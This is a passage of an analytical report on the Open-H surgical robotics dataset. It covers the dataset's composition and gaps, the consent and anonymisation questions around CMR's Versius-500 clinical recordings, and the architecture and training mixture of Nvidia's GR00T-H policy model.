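| Simulation | 84 | 11% | 18 | 15% | 84 |
| Ex vivo | 75 | 10% | 27 | 23% | 75 |
| In vivo | 3 | under 1% | 6 | 5% | 3 |

CMR's clinical recordings, called Versius-500, supply all but 10 of the clinical hours, and most of those 10 come from Rob Surgical's BiTrack robot. CMR's benchtop recordings show operators practicing peg transfer, a standard training exercise in which they pick up small blocks, pass them from one instrument to the other and place them on pegs.

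The robots are just as unevenly represented. Versius has 501 hours. The dVRK, counting its older and newer versions, has about 95 hours across 47 datasets from ten groups, making it the most common robot among the academic contributors. Simulated dVRKs add another 60 hours. The UR5e, a general-purpose industrial arm adapted by researchers for medical experiments, has 34. A robotic colonoscope has 19 hours, a simulator from the Sano Centre in Poland has 16, the Franka Panda (another general-purpose arm) has 11, BiTrack has 9, and Tuodao's surgical robot, Torin, has 6.

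Only 15 of the 20 platforms are physical robots, even counting the two versions of the dVRK separately. Four others exist only in simulation, and one consists of hand-held laparoscopic tools that a person moves directly, which Semaphor Surgical used to record almost an hour of suturing. The collection still contains very different machines, from a two-armed surgical robot to a bending endoscope.

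Gallbladder removal (172 hours), prostate removal (169), hysterectomy (123) and hernia repair (119) make up three quarters of Open-H. Stitching and knot tying account for 57 hours across 30 datasets, and almost half of that time comes from Johns Hopkins. Skills exercises such as peg transfer account for 25 hours, and shorter pieces of tissue handling, such as lifting or pulling, for 19. Another 84 hours fall outside surgery in the usual sense: 54 of ultrasound, including ultrasound-guided needle insertion, and 30 of flexible endoscopy, in which a bending camera travels through the stomach or bowel.

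### How the unit of counting changes the picture

MedTech Spectrum's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI to Support the Future of Robotic Surgery* credits the company with the majority of the surgical data. This is true by hours, since CMR contributed 64% of all hours in Open-H, surgical or not. Its share of video frames is higher, about 78%, because the Versius recordings have a higher frame rate. CMR contributed roughly a quarter of the episodes, since many laboratory episodes last only a few seconds, and 5% of the datasets.

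Most of the hours in Open-H come from one company and show surgeons operating on patients with one model of robot, although 71% of the datasets come from laboratory work on artificial models or tissue outside the body. "More than 50 institutions" and "780 hours" are both fair descriptions, but a reader who combines them may imagine a far more even mixture than Open-H contains.

Frame counts matter for training because a program that drew frames at random would take nearly four out of five from Versius, which is why Nvidia limited that robot's share when it trained GR00T-H. The list of groups is a better guide to how many different robots, rooms and working habits the collection covers. Hours are the best measure of how much activity was recorded, but their content varies widely. An hour of short exercises may include the same needle pickup hundreds of times, while a surgeon in a real operation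 may spend several minutes looking for the right layer of tissue.

The number of datasets is probably the least informative measure, because it depends on how contributors packaged their files. Hong Kong Baptist University's simulated ultrasound is one dataset of 4.5 hours, and its file name suggests that somebody merged 46 smaller ones. Balgrist University Hospital in Zurich instead divided about two hours of simulated ultrasound guidance into five datasets by level, each with 1,024 episodes. If the Hong Kong group had kept its 46 datasets separate, Open-H would have 164 datasets but the same amount of data.

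Some material also seems to appear twice. Three of Balgrist's benchtop ultrasound datasets have the same numbers of episodes and frames as three simulated ones, whose names refer to a synthetic robot. The team probably added a simulated robot to existing scans and kept both versions. The overlap is only about 1.8 of the 780 hours.

More than half of the 119 datasets are shorter than an hour, and these short datasets total about 29 hours, or under 4% of the collection. Three groups supplied just over half of the 279 hours that did not come from CMR: Johns Hopkins with 54, Hong Kong Polytechnic University with 53 and the Chinese University of Hong Kong with 41. The long list of contributors therefore adds variety in small amounts. That variety could be valuable if a model learns something from a few minutes of data from an unfamiliar robot that it would not learn from another hour of Versius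 data, but the inventory alone doesn't show whether it does.

### What counts as a gallbladder removal

Gallbladder removal has the most hours of the four operations but the fewest from patients. Its individual datasets add up to about 170 hours, slightly less than the 172 that Nelson and colleagues give. CMR's clinical recordings supply 79 of those hours, simulators 69 and organs outside the body 23.

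Most of the simulated part is a 53-hour dataset that Hong Kong Polytechnic University contributed, made with a simulated dVRK. It is the largest dataset in Open-H from anyone but CMR. Its 11,520 episodes average exactly 500 frames, or about 17 seconds, so the team probably generated them at a fixed length. They cover only retraction, in which an instrument pulls tissue aside to expose what lies behind it. Retraction is a necessary step of the operation, but a model can't learn from these episodes how to find, clip and cut the duct.

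The Sano Centre's 16 hours come from a simulator in which people perform the task by hand. Experts recorded 6.7 hours and non-experts the rest. Real tissue may stretch or tear differently from the simulated tissue, which behaves as its programmers specified. A total that combines these hours with hours of surgery on patients is a poor measure of how much anyone could learn from the data about the operation.

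### Three contributions from outside CMR

A closer look at three of the larger contributions gives a better idea of the range than the totals do.

The University of Texas at Austin supplied 19.4 hours from a robotic colonoscope, which Nelson and colleagues list as the Cobra. A colonoscope is a long flexible tube with a camera at its tip, which a doctor advances through the large intestine to look for growths. The recordings contain 1,894 episodes of navigation on a benchtop model, averaging 37 seconds each, and the only camera view is the endoscope's. The task is almost entirely steering, with no second arm to coordinate or needle to hold, so the movements have little in common with those of a robot that ties knots.

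This dataset makes up two thirds of the flexible endoscopy in Open-H. The Chinese University of Hong Kong contributed another 8 hours, recorded with a custom endoscope robot during tasks such as finding named parts of the stomach or keeping a mock lesion in view. Johns Hopkins supplied the remaining 2 hours. All the recordings are of benchtop work, so none shows the bowel or stomach of a living person, which contracts and may contain fluid that blocks the camera's view.

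In the Chinese University of Hong Kong's needle recordings, a UR5e arm inserts a needle into ex vivo tissue while an ultrasound probe shows what lies below the surface. The 2,411 episodes average 32 seconds, and each contains the ultrasound picture and the view from an outside camera. The ultrasound shows only a thin slice of tissue, so the needle can disappear from the picture if it drifts slightly to one side. The outside camera still shows the arm and the needle's angle, but not the tip once it has gone in, so a policy would have to combine the two views.

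The recordings total 21.6 hours across five datasets, and the file names indicate different targets. One dataset concerns a blood vessel. In two others, a fish ball and a grape appear to have stood in for tumours. Both are cheap, sensible targets that are visible on ultrasound, but they also show how broad the "ex vivo" category is. The same university supplied another 10.9 hours in which the robot places the probe and retrieves the needle, with extra views from a wrist camera and a depth camera. The university's recordings make up about 60% of the ultrasound hours in Open-H.

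The Johns Hopkins recordings of pig gallbladder surgery are much closer to what people usually mean by surgical robotics. The 17.4 hours show a dVRK-Si operating on organs outside the body and include video from a stereo endoscope and wrist cameras. The recordings strongly resemble ImitateCholec, an earlier collection of pig gallbladder surgery on a dVRK, and the two datasets probably overlap. Earlier policies trained on recordings of this kind have carried out parts of a gallbladder removal on ex vivo tissue.

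The pig recordings total fewer hours than CMR's 79 from patients, but they are in some ways easier to learn from. They have several camera views where Versius has one, and researchers could repeat the same step on many organs. However, an organ on a bench has no circulation and does not move with breathing. A model can learn a lot from these recordings about handling clips and scissors, but little about what to do when a vessel starts to bleed.

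Nvidia trained GR00T-H on the pig gallbladder recordings but left out the colonoscope and needle-insertion data, as well as all other endoscopy, ultrasound and simulation. Nelson and colleagues leave to future work whether one policy can learn from all these types of data. For now, the breadth of Open-H is mostly an opportunity for other developers, and GR00T-H's results don't measure how useful the non-surgical recordings are.

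### What is scarce

Force readings are the rarest signal. Only one ultrasound dataset contains them, a 5.9-hour set from the Technical University of Munich in which a Franka Panda arm scanned benchtop models. It makes up less than 1% of the total hours.

About 500 of the hours were recorded on living tissue, and all but about three of those come from two robots, Versius and BiTrack. The six in vivo datasets also include 1.8 hours from the Technical University of Dresden, in which a UR5e guides an endoscope or holds tissue aside, and 28 minutes of liver dissection with the Torin.

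The gap is most obvious for the dVRK, the robot on which most academic groups develop and test their policies. It has only 27 minutes of recordings involving living bodies, all of them ultrasound. None of the 30 stitching and knot-tying datasets, on any robot, involves living tissue. Surgeons do stitch in the Versius operations, but a dVRK policy could learn from those only by transfer from a robot with different instruments and a single camera view. To find out how a dVRK policy performs when there is bleeding or breathing, researchers will have to make new recordings.

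Failures are even rarer. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that Open-H consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Only two of the 119 datasets have names that identify them as failures. The University of California San Diego contributed 37 minutes of failed attempts to pull tissue aside with a dVRK, and the Sano Centre contributed 10 minutes of failures by non-experts in its simulator. These two datasets make up 47 minutes of the 780 hours, or 0.1%.

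The collection certainly contains other mistakes, since surgeons miss grasps and adjust their grip in ordinary operations, and novices recorded some of the exercises. But without labels, a program can't distinguish a missed grasp from a deliberate movement, and behavior cloning will copy both. Recoveries are somewhat better represented. The Sano Centre has a separate 11-minute dataset of them, and the SutureBot recordings also include some. A policy can learn from these how to recover from an error, but because the recoveries usually succeed, they show less of what an unrecoverable error looks like.

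The shortage of recorded failures matters most for models that predict surgical video. If the needle rises with the jaws in nearly every recording where they close near it, a model trained on those recordings may show the needle rising even when the commanded movement would have missed it by several millimetres. A developer who used that model to test a policy would count a failure as a success. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which failure episodes were critical for training such models, and they ask future contributors to record them deliberately. This gap should be among the easier ones to fill, at least on the bench, where a dropped needle does no harm and many groups presumably already record failures and delete them.

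## The recordings of operations on patients

Nearly all of Open-H's recordings of operations on patients come from Versius-500, CMR Surgical's contribution. Nelson and colleagues list about 489 hours from four operations: prostate removal (169 hours), hysterectomy (122), groin hernia repair (119) and gallbladder removal (79). CMR also supplied about 11 hours of peg-transfer practice on the same robot.

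Versius is a robot for keyhole surgery that lets a surgeon at a console control up to four instruments at a time, as CMR Surgical (2019) explains in a leaflet for patients. Each arm stands on its own wheeled unit beside the patient, according to *A database to record safety information from patients who have had surgery* (2019), an entry in ISRCTN's public register of clinical studies.

### Operations cut into one-minute pieces

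Each episode in Versius-500 is a piece of an operation lasting about 59 seconds, and the 169 hours of prostate removal are divided into 10,329 of them. At 60 rows a second, an episode has about 3,500 rows of kinematics. Two hours of recording would fill about 120 episodes. Nelson and colleagues describe the clinical material as complete procedures lasting several hours, so the episodes together probably cover most of each operation. Hernia repair and hysterectomy episodes have the same average length, which suggests that CMR divided the recordings by time rather than by surgical step. A Versius episode may therefore begin halfway through a cut, whereas a SutureBot episode shows one part of a stitch from start to finish.

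Developers can put the pieces of one operation back in order only if each piece has an operation number and a position, and Nelson and colleagues do not describe either. Without them, a model can learn from at most about a minute of continuous surgery at a time. Testing also becomes harder, because if one piece of an operation is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model has already seen that patient's anatomy and its score will be too high.

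Their account also omits the number of operations, patients, surgeons and hospitals. If each operation produced one to two hours of recording, 489 hours would represent roughly 250 to 490 operations. That is a respectable number of patients, but if only a few surgeons performed the operations, a model would learn those surgeons' habits.

### Why the next move is hard to predict

In peg transfer, one picture is nearly enough to determine the next movement. If a block is on the left peg and the instrument's jaws are open and empty, the instrument should go to the block, regardless of how the previous block got to its peg.

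In gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to close and cut the small duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Cutting the main bile duct by mistake causes a serious injury, so the surgeon needs to know where a tube leads before cutting it. A picture of a thin tube between open scissor blades may not show this, and the surgeon may have checked it ten minutes earlier from a different angle. Two pictures can look the same even though one surgeon is ready to cut and the other still has tissue to clear away.

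Nelson and colleagues name earlier events, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences as influences that a single image does not show. They call clinical operations non-Markovian, which means that the present observation doesn't contain everything needed to predict what comes next. Write $o_t$ for the picture and $a_t$ for the surgeon's action, as before, $h$ for what has happened so far, and $c$ for the facts about the patient and the surgeon. The surgeon acts on all of them, but a policy that receives only the picture can at best learn

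$$p(a_t \mid o_t) = \sum_{h,\,c} p(a_t \mid o_t, h, c)\; p(h, c \mid o_t)$$

A policy that chooses its action from the current picture alone learns an average over every history and patient that could have produced that picture. If surgeons cut in 70% of the moments that look the same, a perfectly trained policy will also cut in 70% of them, but it cannot identify the moments in which cutting is right.

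Policies that generate one coherent movement instead of averaging several don't solve this, because only one of the possible actions may be right for the patient. They work well when either choice is fine, such as when an instrument can pass an obstacle on either side.

Rejoining the episodes matters because a policy with a longer memory would do better. But some of the missing information is not in the video. The surgeon may have read the patient's scans and notes beforehand, and Nelson and colleagues list no such records among the contents of Versius-500. The surgeon also judged depth from a three-dimensional picture, while the inventory lists only a single endoscope view.

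Surgeons' preferences are an easier problem to solve. If the files had a code for each surgeon, a model could learn to tell one surgeon's habits from the choices all surgeons make. The code would also make the surgeons easier to identify.

The recordings can still be useful for training because many movements within an operation, such as following a retreating edge of tissue with the grasper, depend mostly on what is visible at that moment. The problem is also smaller for models that predict surgical video, because they receive the robot's movement as an input and only have to predict its effect. Nvidia used Versius-500 to train both video prediction and GR00T-H, but limited these recordings to 20% of GR00T-H's training steps.

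### Labels made by people and by a model

Labels can supply some of the missing context. A phase label gives the stage of the operation, such as freeing the gallbladder from the liver, and a gesture label gives a short action, such as grasping or cutting. Nelson and colleagues labelled part of the footage by hand and used a video model, LemonFM, to label much more of it.

| Operation | Labelled by hand | Labelled by LemonFM | Accuracy of LemonFM |
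| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallbladder removal | 500 minutes (phases, gestures) | 80 hours | phases about 0.65, gestures 0.56 |
| Hysterectomy | 1,000 minutes (phases) | 124 hours | phases 0.75 |
| Groin hernia repair | 32 minutes (masks, actions) | none reported | |
| Prostate removal | none reported | none reported | |

The hand labels cover about 25 hours, or 5% of the clinical recordings. The hernia labels are the most detailed. Annotators labeled five frames per second, about 9,600 in all, marking which pixels belonged to instruments and anatomy and classifying the action. These frames come from only 13 episodes, which average about two and a half minutes. Either the team chose unusually long episodes or it counted episodes differently here.

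LemonFM had already learned from a large amount of other surgical video. Its training set, *LEMON*, contains 938 hours from more than 4,000 videos that its developers collected online. The model learned general visual features from these videos by self-supervised learning, which does not require a person to label each frame. In *LEMON* (2025), the developers tested it on recognizing phases, instruments and actions and on outlining objects in the picture. It beat earlier surgical models, by 8 to 10 percentage points on a measure of overlap in phase recognition. Nelson's team then fine-tuned it on the hand-labelled Versius footage and had it label all the gallbladder and hysterectomy recordings, about 204 hours. (The inventory gives 201 hours for the same two operations.)

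The team measured these accuracies on hand-labelled footage that it kept out of training. If they hold for the rest of the footage and count each moment equally, the phase label is wrong for about 28 of the 80 gallbladder hours and 31 of the 124 hysterectomy hours. The gesture label is wrong for about 35 of the 80 gallbladder hours. If phase and gesture errors are independent, both labels are right at the same moment in only about 36% of the gallbladder footage.

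These figures are hard to interpret. Nelson and colleagues do not report how often a model would be right by always guessing the longest phase, or which phases LemonFM confuses. Errors of a few seconds at the boundary between two phases would do little harm. It would be much worse if LemonFM regularly mistook the minutes before the surgeon cuts the duct for the minutes after. Nelson and colleagues also do not say whether the test footage came from separate operations. If it didn't, 0.65 and 0.75 are probably too high.

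Labels this unreliable are still useful for searching. If an operation had ten phases of equal length, and a model was right 65% of the time with its errors spread evenly, about 65 of every 100 clips labelled as a given phase would show that phase, compared with 10 of every 100 clips chosen at random. A person could then discard the wrong ones by eye. The labels could also help developers balance a training set, so that it doesn't consist mostly of the longest phases, or choose which hours experts should label next.

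The phase labels in Versius-500 may also work as extra training material alongside better labels. *SurgVIL* offers some support for this with a different kind of label, instrument movements estimated from public surgical video. Its team added 500 such episodes of needle pickup and 700 of cutting to its own laboratory recordings. The estimates were less accurate than the robot's own record, but the team considered them more informative than video alone. This is only weak evidence about Versius-500, because errors in movement may affect a policy quite differently from errors in phase.

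The generated labels are unsuitable for deciding when a robot may clip or cut, or for use as the correct answers in a test, because a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce LemonFM's mistakes. Both uses require hand labels, and there are none for prostate removal, the operation with the most recorded hours.

### Anonymisation and consent

In the statement that Surgical Robotics Technology published, CMR calls the recordings "anonymised" but does not say how it anonymised them or whether the patients and surgeons agreed to a public release. Nelson and colleagues do not report an ethics approval or a consent procedure for Versius-500. On the dataset's page, Nvidia gives the license and, in a general paragraph on ethics, asks developers to make sure that the data meets their industry's requirements. Nvidia does not mention patients' consent or anonymisation on the page.

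This isn't evidence that CMR did anything wrong. European data protection law, for example, doesn't cover information from which nobody could reasonably identify a person. A company may be able to publish properly anonymised recordings without asking each patient, although a hospital's contract or ethics board may still require consent. Whether the law allows this depends on how well the recordings are anonymised, which outsiders can't judge without a description of the method.

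US law probably does not apply to most of the recordings. CMR Surgical (2026) wrote in July that the US regulator had cleared its newer robot, Versius Plus, for gallbladder removal and was still considering hysterectomy. The other three operations, which make up 410 of the 489 hours, therefore probably took place mostly outside the US. CMR Surgical's *U.S. Privacy Notice* (2025) lists research and product development among the uses of personal information but does not mention surgical video, so it would be of little help even for recordings made in the US.

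CMR has been much more explicit about a different collection. In 2019 it set up a registry of medical records from Versius operations, to monitor the robot's safety. In the patient leaflet and consent form, CMR Surgical told patients that:

- taking part was voluntary and would not affect their care;
- the surgeon would share details such as age, weight, diagnosis and complications under a number, and only the hospital could match that number to a name;
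- outside partners would need approval for a specific project before they could use the information;
- patients could withdraw at any time, but CMR would keep what it already had.

The leaflet does not mention video, and nothing public connects the registry with Versius-500. Consent to the registry would be a poor basis for releasing the recordings anyway, because CMR promised to share registry information only with approved partners, while anyone can download Open-H. CMR did write a clear consent form for registry patients. A similar document for Versius-500, or an explanation of why CMR didn't need one, would answer most of the questions about consent.

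The surgeons' position is even less clear. A recording of an operation also shows the surgeon's hesitations and mistakes, and a surgeon may reasonably worry about how a lawyer or an employer would use it. Hospitals have no settled practice that would clarify their position. In England and Wales, only a minority of National Health Service services routinely record operations, and they vary considerably in how they record and store the video.

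### What could identify a patient or a surgeon

The American College of Surgeons' *HIPAA and Media Rights Agreement* gives a useful list of patient identifiers to look for. (HIPAA is the US health privacy law.) The agreement requires speakers at one of the college's meetings to remove from their material patients' names, locations, biometric identifiers, full or partial photographs of faces, and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

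Names and numbers are easy to remove if somebody checks the file names and any on-screen text as well as the spreadsheets. Faces are harder. Staff take the endoscope out of the abdomen during an operation to clean the lens, and it may keep recording. For a few seconds it can film the patient, the staff or a whiteboard with the day's schedule. Software can find and delete most of these moments, but it has to find practically all of them across several hundred operations. Recording times are also a risk, because someone who knew the date, hospital and type of operation might be able to identify the patient from the hospital's schedule alone.

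Unique characteristics are harder to remove. Someone who knew the case might recognize an unusual anatomy or an old implant, though a stranger couldn't identify a patient from their gallbladder. A person with another copy of the video could match the pictures. Such copies may well exist, because CMR Surgical's *Versius Clinical Insights*, a tool for hospitals, lets surgeons watch video of their own cases and see the patients' outcomes. Anyone with access to that archive already knows more about the patient than Open-H would reveal, so matching is a serious danger mainly if an archive leaks. The remaining risk to patients is probably low if CMR removed the dates and the footage from outside the body.

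Surgeons may be easier to identify than patients, because one surgeon can appear in many operations and the kinematics record how that person moves. Someone with other recordings of the same surgeon's operations could try to match the movements. It is not known whether this would work on Versius-500, but blurring the video would not prevent it.

Rejoining the parts of each operation and adding medical histories and surgeon codes would make the recordings better for training by giving a model more context. That context would also make patients and surgeons easier to identify.

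One compromise is to control access. *Endoscapes2023, A Critical View of Safety and Surgical Scene Segmentation Dataset* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2024) describes 201 videos of gallbladder operations that users can download only after accepting conditions. The dataset wouldn't count as open data under the policy of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, which requires that anyone can use the data without asking permission or signing an agreement.

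Open-H is fully public, and its page showed more than 61,000 downloads in one month. One user can account for many downloads, but there are certainly copies that neither CMR nor Nvidia controls. If a patient objected now, the companies would first have to find the episodes of that patient's operation, which may be impossible if CMR anonymised them well. They could then delete those episodes from the official version, but not from the copies.

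## How GR00T-H is built and trained

GR00T-H, the vision-language-action model trained on Open-H, has about 3 billion parameters and two main parts. A vision-language model called Cosmos-2B processes the camera images and the written instruction, and a diffusion transformer turns the result into robot movements. Both parts come from GR00T N1.6, a general model for humanoid robots that Nvidia released in December 2025. GR00T-H has the same design but has been trained further on surgical recordings.

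### One decision, step by step

Suppose a needle lies on a silicone pad below a dVRK's instruments, and the instruction is "pick up the needle". The software takes the latest picture from one lens of the endoscope and from each wrist camera, and scales each to 224 by 392 pixels. A vision encoder divides the pictures into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The words of the instruction also become tokens. The software places all the picture tokens in one sequence, followed by the instruction tokens, so the same network can work with one camera or several.

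The diffusion transformer then produces the next 50 movements together, as a chunk. At 30 movements a second, a chunk covers about 1.7 seconds. With ten numbers per arm, as in the SutureBot recordings, a chunk for two arms contains 1,000 numbers. These start as random noise. The software runs the transformer several times, and each run brings them closer to a usable movement. Nvidia (2026) reports speeds for GR00T N1.7, the next general model in the series, using four runs per chunk. In each run, some of the transformer's 32 layers relate the 50 movements to one another so that they form a continuous path, and others relate them to the images and the instruction so that the path leads to the needle.

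Finally, the software converts the numbers into instrument positions. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

GR00T-H makes this decision without the robot's own measurements of where its arms are. The base model accepts these measurements, but Nelson and colleagues set the dropout for them to 100%, so the model never received them in training. They don't explain why, but the dVRK's inaccurate joint sensors are a likely reason. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports using stronger restrictions on this input to keep the general model from overfitting.

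GR00T-H also works from current observations and an instruction for the current subtask. Any context missing from the images has to come from the instruction, so a person or another program has to decide when to switch from "pick up the needle" to the next instruction.

### From random noise to a movement

The method for turning noise into movements is flow matching. Let $A$ be the recorded chunk of movements and $\epsilon$ a chunk of random numbers of the same size. Training picks a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and calculates a point on the straight line between them:

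$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the point is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The direction from the noise to the movement is the velocity

$$\frac{dA^\tau}{d\tau} = A - \epsilon$$

If one of the 1,000 numbers should be 2 and its random value is −1, for instance, then a quarter of the way along the line it is −0.25, and the velocity is 3. The network receives the partly noisy chunk, the value of $\tau$, and the encoded images and instruction, which are written together as $c$ below. Training adjusts it to predict the velocity, using a loss that a robotics project at Carnegie Mellon University writes out in equivalent form:

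$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| V_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, c) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

When the model controls a robot, there is no recorded movement to aim for. The software starts with noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves the numbers a short distance in that direction and repeats. With four runs, each step covers a quarter of the way:

$$A^{\tau + 1/4} = A^\tau + \tfrac{1}{4}\, V_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, c)$$

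This is still behavior cloning, since the targets come from recorded demonstrations, but it avoids averaging demonstrations that disagree. If half the demonstrations pass the obstacle on the right (+1) and half on the left (−1), an averaging policy would output 0. Flow matching instead starts from a random number, such as 0.6. At first both routes are equally likely, so a perfectly trained network moves the number towards the middle, to 0.45 and then 0.37. By then a positive number is much more likely to belong to a demonstration that went right, so the next steps move it to 0.49 and then 1. A start at −0.6 would end at −1.

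When the demonstrations support several movements equally, the random start therefore determines which one the policy produces. The same picture can lead to different movements on different attempts, which is one reason a single successful trial is weak evidence of how well a policy works.

### One model for many robots

A Versius and a dVRK have different joints, so joint angles for one would be meaningless on the other. Nelson and colleagues converted the recordings to movements of the instrument tip relative to its current position and orientation. "Two millimetres forward and slightly to the left" can describe a movement on either robot. Each robot's own software calculates how its joints combine to move the tip, so the model doesn't have to learn this.

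Relative movements also worked better than absolute positions in the general model. Nvidia found them smoother and more accurate, although with small datasets the errors tend to accumulate and the policy becomes worse at correcting them. That drawback matters for surgical laboratories, which often have little data for a new task. (In the March version of the GR00T-H model card, Nvidia wrote that the model used absolute positions. It later changed the word to "relative", which agrees with the paper and the code.)

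GR00T-H represents orientation with six numbers, two rows of a rotation matrix, as in the SutureBot recordings. Three angles would be more compact, but nearly identical orientations can have very different values, such as 359 degrees and 1 degree. Quaternions use four numbers but have two descriptions of every orientation. The six-number form has neither problem, which makes it easier for a network to learn. The network's outputs rarely form an exact rotation, but software can correct them by making the two rows perpendicular and of length 1.

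Even in this common form, the same numbers can produce different movements in two robots of the same make, because the cables that move their instruments stretch with use. When a motor reverses, it may have to take up some slack before the instrument's tip moves, so the tip's position depends on which way the motor was turning, an effect called hysteresis. Movements also vary between different instruments on the same arm.

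A worn robot's tip might move only 9 millimetres for every 10 commanded. A surgeon watching the video compensates by moving the hand controls further, so the recording contains a command of about 11 millimetres for a needle 10 millimetres away. If a new robot and a worn one shared an output layer, training would produce a compromise slightly wrong for both.

Nelson and colleagues therefore gave each robot configuration its own small output network, while all configurations share the large networks that process images and plan movements. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on the first model in the series, similarly describes separate small networks for different kinds of robot. GR00T-H extends this to separate installations of the same robot.

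The separation between robots may be incomplete. Nelson and colleagues list 14 groups in the training mixture, nine of which use da Vinci research robots. The largest group combines ten datasets from Johns Hopkins, at least two from the older dVRK and others from the dVRK-Si. If that group has a single output network, different machines share it. A trained output network also can't account for wear that occurs after training, and a robot outside the training mixture has no output network. Both are reasons to fine-tune GR00T-H on recent recordings from the robot that will use it.

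The last step in making the data comparable is normalisation. For each number $a$ in a movement, training subtracts the average $\mu$ for that robot configuration and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

It then limits $z$ to between −5 and 5, so that a rare sensor error can't dominate. Nelson and colleagues calculated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each of the 50 steps. All the movements start from the current position, so the first may typically be 0.3 millimetres and the last 10 millimetres. With a single $\sigma$ of 6 millimetres for the whole chunk, the first movement would become about 0.05, and an error in it would barely change the loss. But the first movements are the ones the robot carries out before the cameras supply new pictures.

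Where a configuration has several datasets, the team combined their statistics using each dataset's share of training, $w_i$:

$$\mu = \sum_i w_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i\left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\right) - \mu^2$$

This keeps a long but rarely sampled dataset from determining the scale for the others.

### The training recipe

Training had three stages. Nvidia first trained GR00T N1.6 on general data. For this version, it added several thousand hours of teleoperated recordings from two-armed and humanoid robots. This stage took 300,000 steps of 16,384 examples each, or about 4.9 billion examples in total.

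Nelson and colleagues then post-trained it on 601 hours of Open-H. They adjusted all the model's parameters, including those that process images, in 65,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. That comes to about 67 million examples, less than 2% as many as in the general training. The run took a day and a half on 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 1,150 chip-hours. A well-funded university group could probably afford to repeat it, but not the general training.

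The team left ultrasound, flexible endoscopy and simulation out of the 601 hours of post-training data because it wanted a large, coherent set of real surgical tasks. Nvidia still lists robotic ultrasound among GR00T-H's intended research uses. A developer could fine-tune the model for ultrasound, but its post-training included no ultrasound data. The training mixture also has no data from Virtual Incision's MIRA, although MIRA is a surgical robot and the team later used it in tests.

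During training, the software randomly cropped images slightly, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, changed their color and brightness, and blanked out patches. It also hid some camera views part of the time. These changes discourage a model from relying on one camera angle or one laboratory's lighting. The model receives a single endoscope view even when the recording is stereo, so it has to infer depth from the wrist cameras or from cues within one image.

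Developers chose among many saved versions and settings using both trials on real robots and Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a system that tests policies in generated video.

The third stage is fine-tuning for a particular robot and task. Nelson and colleagues recommend freezing the vision-language model, to preserve what it learned from surgical images, and training only the parts that produce movements. For SutureBot, they used about six hours of recordings. *SurgVIL* fine-tuned GR00T-H for 25,000 steps of 64 examples each to pick up needles, and for 35,000 steps to cut the duct or artery in gallbladder surgery. When a fine-tuned general model performs poorly, Nvidia recommends DAgger, a method in which people supply corrections for situations the policy encounters when it runs.

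### How much the Versius hours count

Versius supplied 497 of the 601 hours (83%) and about 90% of the frames. Those hours consist of almost all its clinical recordings and about 8 hours of peg transfer. If training had sampled in proportion to hours, five out of six examples would have come from this robot.

Under Nelson and colleagues' 20% cap, Versius supplied 19.2% of the training examples. The table combines their training mixture with the hours from their Open-H inventory, which total slightly more than 601.

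| Source | Hours | Share of training | Weight of one hour (Versius = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versius | 497 | 19.2% | 1 |
| Johns Hopkins | 52 | 40.3% | 20 |
| dVRK robots at six other groups | 38 | 29.2% | 20 |
| Rob Surgical's BiTrack | 9 | 7.2% | 20 |
| Tuodao's Torin | 6 | 3.7% | 16 |
| Dresden's UR5e | under 1 | 0.3% | 11 |

The 497 hours of Versius data accounted for 19.2% of the training, or about 0.039 percentage points per hour. The remaining 104 hours accounted for 80.8%, or about 0.78 points per hour. An hour of the other data therefore had about 20 times as much weight as an hour of Versius data.

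The cap reduced the influence of the Versius recordings, but about 12.8 million training examples still came from them, roughly seven for every second of recording. Each example includes a chunk of 50 movements, so the model probably encountered most parts of the operations. It encountered the other recordings far more often, on average nearly five times per stored row if training used all the rows.

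GR00T-H was trained mostly on data from da Vinci research robots, which produced 69% of the training examples. Johns Hopkins alone supplied twice as many examples as CMR. Only about a quarter of the examples came from operations on patients. Neither Open-H's total of 780 hours nor its 489 clinical hours from Versius is a good guide to what GR00T-H was trained on.

Nelson and colleagues say they set the cap to keep any one robot, setting or type of task from dominating, so it isn't evidence that a clinical hour is only a twentieth as useful as a laboratory hour for learning control. They did not reduce the weight of Rob Surgical's recordings, which also come from patients. As a result, six BiTrack operations had more than a third as much influence as all the Versius recordings put together. The team also tuned its recipe partly with Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a dVRK simulator trained on SutureBot.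 Tuning this way favors data that helps a dVRK stitch, and could easily miss a benefit to Versius or to surgery on living tissue.

Still, judging by the mixture, the 497 hours were probably less useful for control than one would expect from so much footage. A one-minute clip of a hysterectomy often lacks the context that explains the surgeon's next movement, and it has no clear subtask like "pick up the needle". More of these clips would have left less training time for shorter tasks with obvious goals. Half of the training for Nvidia's video simulator, which only has to predict the effect of a movement, used Versius data.

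*SurgVIL* provides some evidence that real-tissue recordings can help with control when selected for a particular task. The team trained ACT, GR00T-H and π0, a general-purpose VLA, on 500 needle pickups from a laboratory pad, with or without 500 clips from surgical video. On average across matched pairs of policies, adding the clips raised success by 29 percentage points on pig liver and gallbladder and by 14 points on chicken breast with fake blood, but lowered it by less than 2 points on the pad. Doubling the laboratory recordings to 1,000 instead helped slightly on the pad but worsened performance on tissue.

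The movements attached to those clips were estimates, and in separate checks the estimated position of a needle driver was off by about 6 millimetres on average. The movements that a Versius robot itself records during an operation should be more accurate. However, the clips showed the same short task on a da Vinci robot, while most Versius footage shows other tasks on a different robot.

*SurgVIL* also tested whether the clips' benefit came from the images of tissue or from the movements. Replacing the estimated movements with zeros cut the improvement in success on tissue from 16.7 points to 2.5. The estimates were therefore useful, but the test probably understates the value of the images, because the zeros also teach a policy to stay still when it sees tissue.

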